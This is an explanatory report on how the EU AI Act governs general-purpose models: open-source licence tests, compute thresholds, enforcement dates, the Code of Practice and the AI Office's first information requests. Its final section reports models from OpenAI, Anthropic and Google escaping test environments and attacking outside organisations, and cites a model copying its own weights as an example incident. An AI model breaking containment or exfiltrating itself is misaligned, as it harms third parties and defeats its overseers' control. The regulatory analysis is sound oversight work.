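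A model released under Apache 2.0 with no added terms easily passes the licence test. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work if they pass on the licence and notices and mark the files they changed. Osborne and colleagues think Apache 2.0, MIT (another common software licence) and OpenMDW (a licence meant for models) likely qualify. Their example of a partly exempt model is OLMo 2, an Apache-licensed language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The licence doesn't affect a model's tier. OLMo 2's largest version has 32 billion parameters and would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so they reasonably place it in the lower tier.

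The Chinese company Moonshot AI has moved away from such terms. It released Kimi K2 under its *Modified MIT License* (2025), which added only one requirement to the MIT text (Willison, 2026). Products with more than 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The number of users can trigger this requirement, but it only requires giving credit, which the Commission allows. K2 therefore probably passes the licence test.

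Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 does not qualify for the open-source exemption, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, because its licence requires some companies to get a separate commercial licence for a particular use. A company that offers customers direct access to language models as a service needs an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months. A European cloud provider with $25 million in revenue would need such an agreement before using K3 commercially, while a carmaker of any size could use the model internally without one.

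It may well be above. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. The usual convention, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows, is to count only active parameters in the formula:

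6 × (104 × 10^9) × D > 10^25, so D > 1.6 × 10^13

K3 therefore crosses the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number of tokens, pre-training alone took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The compute used for post-training and for generating private synthetic data also counts towards the total, and could easily make up the difference.

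The case is even stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described it as a post-trained version of K3 and expected it to become the world's top open-weight model. Its cumulative compute includes all the compute used for K3 plus that used for the new training.

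### How open-source organisations responded

Osborne and colleagues present the exemption as good news for open-source developers but find the boundary of "commercial activity" unclear. The boundary matters because someone who releases a model outside any commercial activity is not a provider, so has no duties to be exempt from. They point to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists should not count as commercial. They also cite a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which treats open-source software similarly if its makers don't monetise it. They acknowledge that this law probably doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act.

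The Commission's reading of the research exemption is more doubtful. The AI Act excludes models that are developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The guidelines extend this to development "primarily aimed" at releasing a model as a scientific artifact. A university that also licenses its model to companies could therefore qualify under the guidelines but not under the Act.

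Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) supports the rules for general-purpose models but criticises the Commission's template for the training summary, which falls short of Mozilla's expectations "in many respects". The template is especially important for open-source developers because the summary is one of the two duties they keep. It also requires more disclosure from those who train on open data, since, according to Osborne and colleagues, providers must fully disclose publicly available datasets but need only give a general description of private ones.

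Some of the groups' influence came earlier, during the drafting of the Code of Practice. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* says that open-source projects could not have complied with the first draft. The third draft made acceptable use policies optional. A required list of forbidden uses would have been hard to reconcile with a licence that permits any use.

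### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the public repositories of models, datasets and demonstration apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards (the description pages), over a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages (notes on changes) for the AI Act's name, abbreviation or number.

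Two coders independently classified the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96% of them, with a κ of 0.93. They discarded more than half, mostly because the abbreviation "AIA" also matched other things, such as the code for the Arosi language. The rest fell into five groups:

| Content | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about compliance or responsibility | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Material explaining the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
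| Compliance tools | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Claims that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleged violations | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

Only about one model card in 3,000 mentions the Act. The compliance statements are typically a sentence or a paragraph long, and often assert compliance or pass responsibility to users without explaining how anyone complies. One owner mistook the Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion for a threshold in the Act itself. One user opened ten of the 15 discussions alleging violations, and others reported that user as spam in three of them. The Act appears to have had at least one practical effect, as the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 wrote that they had retired these image models partly to get ahead of its requirements.

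Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers disclose nothing because they rely, often mistakenly, on the open-source exemption. Their data support this suspicion, since a third of the model repositories have no model card, where usage information usually appears. They also cite Stalnaker and colleagues, who found that only 37.8% of models on the platform declare a machine-readable licence. Even a valid exemption would not explain complete silence, because the copyright policy and training summary are still required.

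The one-in-3,000 figure is not a compliance rate. Most of these repositories probably have no duties under these rules, because they contain datasets, apps, small models or lightly fine-tuned copies. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider can also comply without mentioning the Act on a card. The Code of Practice encourages providers to publish their copyright policy but doesn't require it, and the search would have missed a training summary in a separate file. A statement on a card doesn't prove that the provider complies, either. To measure compliance, researchers would have to start with the few hundred models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and check each one for a qualifying licence and a training summary.

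## When the rules are enforced and what signing the Code of Practice changes

The date a provider's duties start depends mainly on when it released its general-purpose model. To show that it meets those duties, the provider can use the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

### Three dates

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For two models released a few months apart, this works out as follows:

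| Date | Model released in June 2025 | Model released in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The provider has two years to comply | The duties apply as soon as the model is released |
| 2 August 2026 | The transition period continues | The Commission can investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | The provider must comply, and the Commission can enforce | No change |

Section 5.3 of the guidelines applies the transition period to an older model's whole lifecycle, including any later training by the same provider. If a provider retrains its June 2025 model in March 2026, the new version still has until August 2027 to comply. If the provider instead releases a successor that month, built from a new large pre-training run, the successor has to comply at once, 17 months earlier, even though users might hardly notice the difference between the two.

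Providers of older models also don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

During the first year, the Commission could already decide which models belonged in the systemic-risk tier but couldn't yet punish anyone. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists to monitor models in the meantime. According to the European Commission's FAQ, companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully carried it out would count as acting in good faith.

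The guidelines are less clear on whether a company can be fined for what it failed to do in that year. They announce fines for providers who are "not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. This suggests that the provider of the September 2025 model is unlikely to be fined if it finished its paperwork in July 2026, but the Commission doesn't promise that.

The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change any of the three dates. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The powers over model providers took effect as planned. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) still advises providers to check which of their models benefit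 from the transition period.

### Notifying the Commission before training ends

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and that period can begin before the model exists, as soon as the provider learns that it will cross the 10^25 threshold. Under Section 2.3.2, providers are expected to estimate cumulative compute before a large training run starts, because they allocate computing resources in advance.

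Suppose a company plans a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. By the 6PD formula, training would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate. With 3.75 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company would not have to notify but would have to keep tracking its actual and expected compute. If it decided halfway through to extend the run to 4.5 trillion tokens, the estimate would rise to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and the two weeks would start then. Post-training could also raise the estimate enough to require notification.

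The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission expected notifications by 16 August 2025 for models that were in training or planned on 2 August 2025 and due for release later. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself place the model in the upper tier and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

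### Contesting the classification

Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, usually because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to include details of the architecture, data and training techniques. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Because the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, a mediocre model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better chance of succeeding than one at 10^26.

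Section 2.3.3 does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the comparison changes over time. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2023 could fall far short of it in 2026. As long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, providers should therefore find it easier to contest the classification of new models just above it.

It helps less with a model that was at the frontier on release and has since fallen behind, because the provider presents its arguments with the notification. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission placed in the upper tier by its own decision under the criteria in Annex XIII. Their providers can request one after six months if they have new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The provider of a model classified by its compute has no comparable procedure, which seems hard to justify if the tier is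 meant for the most advanced models.

Providers cannot rely on safety measures, whether planned or already in place, to take a model out of the upper tier. If a model could give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the Commission considers that it poses a systemic risk even if the provider has trained it to refuse and filters suspicious requests. The provider must continuously assess and reduce that risk. Otherwise a company could leave the upper tier because of its safeguards and would then have no duty under that tier to keep them working. The provider can still count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce the risk.

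A provider that contests the classification must still meet all its duties while it waits for a decision, even if its arguments are right. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only once the provider learns of the decision. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable.

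### What a signature changes

The guidelines set out who has which duties, and the Code describes how to meet them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, but others may follow it too.

If a company signs the whole Code, the Commission will focus on checking whether it keeps its commitments, so the company knows roughly what the AI Office will look for. The Commission may also reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out.

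A company that leaves out a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. It still has to comply with copyright law and document its models, but it has to show in some other way that it does.

In Section 5.1, the Commission expects a company that signs no part of the Code to report to the AI Office how it meets all its duties and explain why its measures are enough, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The Commission says such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Being expected to justify its measures against the Code may make the Code seem less voluntary to a company that hasn't signed it.

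Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that it complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until European standards bodies have written them and the Commission has approved them. If a provider follows such a standard, the Commission has to show that the provider does not comply. A signatory that follows the Code fully has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still find that its measures fall short of the Act. If suitable standards aren't ready in time, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

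### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included 26 companies that signed the full Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the large signatories had reservations. When Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that the company would sign, he said the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach.

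Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, the day the guidelines came out, that the company would not sign the Code. He said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the rules. The complaint that the Code goes too far has some force, because a company that considers a measure excessive may not want to promise it publicly. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta still has all its duties under the Act, and working out its own way of meeting them probably creates more uncertainty than following a published list.

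CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, also thought the Code too burdensome, while others found it too weak. The Future Society, a non-profit, complained that the AI Office would receive important information only after a model was on the market. A coalition of authors, publishers, musicians and other rights holders rejected the whole package, including the guidelines, because it did too little to protect their work from AI companies.

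### Powers, fines and staff

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three-quarters of it.

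The AI Office takes reports of problems from outside. It has opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a separate one for companies that build on others' models, according to the Commission's press release, reposted as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that build on a provider's model may be the first to notice that its documentation is missing or wrong.

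Staff are scarcer. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned numbers inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

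### The first requests for information

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. That is almost one company for each member of the evaluation unit. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

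The Commission asked about copyright as well as safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Commission also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 101 of the Act the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers.

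The same power could help with a weakness in the systemic-risk threshold, which is that providers calculate their own compute. An open letter in November 2026 asked for checks on these self-declared figures. The AI Office could ask for the number of chips and hours as well as the number of parameters and tokens, and compare the results of the two formulas in Annex A.2. If a provider reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP but had run 5,000 H100 chips for 50 days at 50% utilisation, the hardware formula would give about 1.07 × 10^25:

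5,000 × (4.32 × 10^6 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.07 × 10^25

That would justify further questions, but it wouldn't prove that the provider had misreported, because the guidelines allow an error of 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Checks would catch large understatements more reliably than small ones near the threshold.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

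The Commission's most serious inquiries followed accidents during model testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

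According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their models under control and added that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. A recall would work mainly for models that run on the provider's own servers.

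The AI Office then sent the two companies formal requests because it found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen said there that the AI Office was asking, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

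Lawyers have objected that the Act exempts research and that both incidents happened during testing. The strength of this objection depends partly on which models were involved. The exemption seems to apply if a model had never been on the EU market. But if the company was testing a new version of a model it already sold in the EU, the two count as one model under Section 2.2, and the provider must assess its systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

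The Commission can also cite the notification rule, which shows that some duties begin before release. But a duty to announce a model early doesn't establish that the Act covers everything the model does in a test.

The guidelines are more helpful on what counts as a serious incident, which a provider of a systemic-risk model must report. In Section 5.2 the Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", such as cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. The second example shows that the Commission was considering harm that models cause as well as attacks on them. A model that hacks another company plausibly falls under this wording, although the text doesn't mention that case. The Commission can rely on the wording only if the Act applies to the test.

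On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By 6 December it had not announced a formal case or a fine against any model provider.

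A fine would still take some time after a case opened. The procedural rules, which the European Commission adopted as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, have been in force since 10 August. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what they cover, including companies' access to the file and their written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings. OpenAI and Anthropic could use those observations to argue that the research exemption applies. If the Commission fined them anyway, they could take the question to the Court of Justice.
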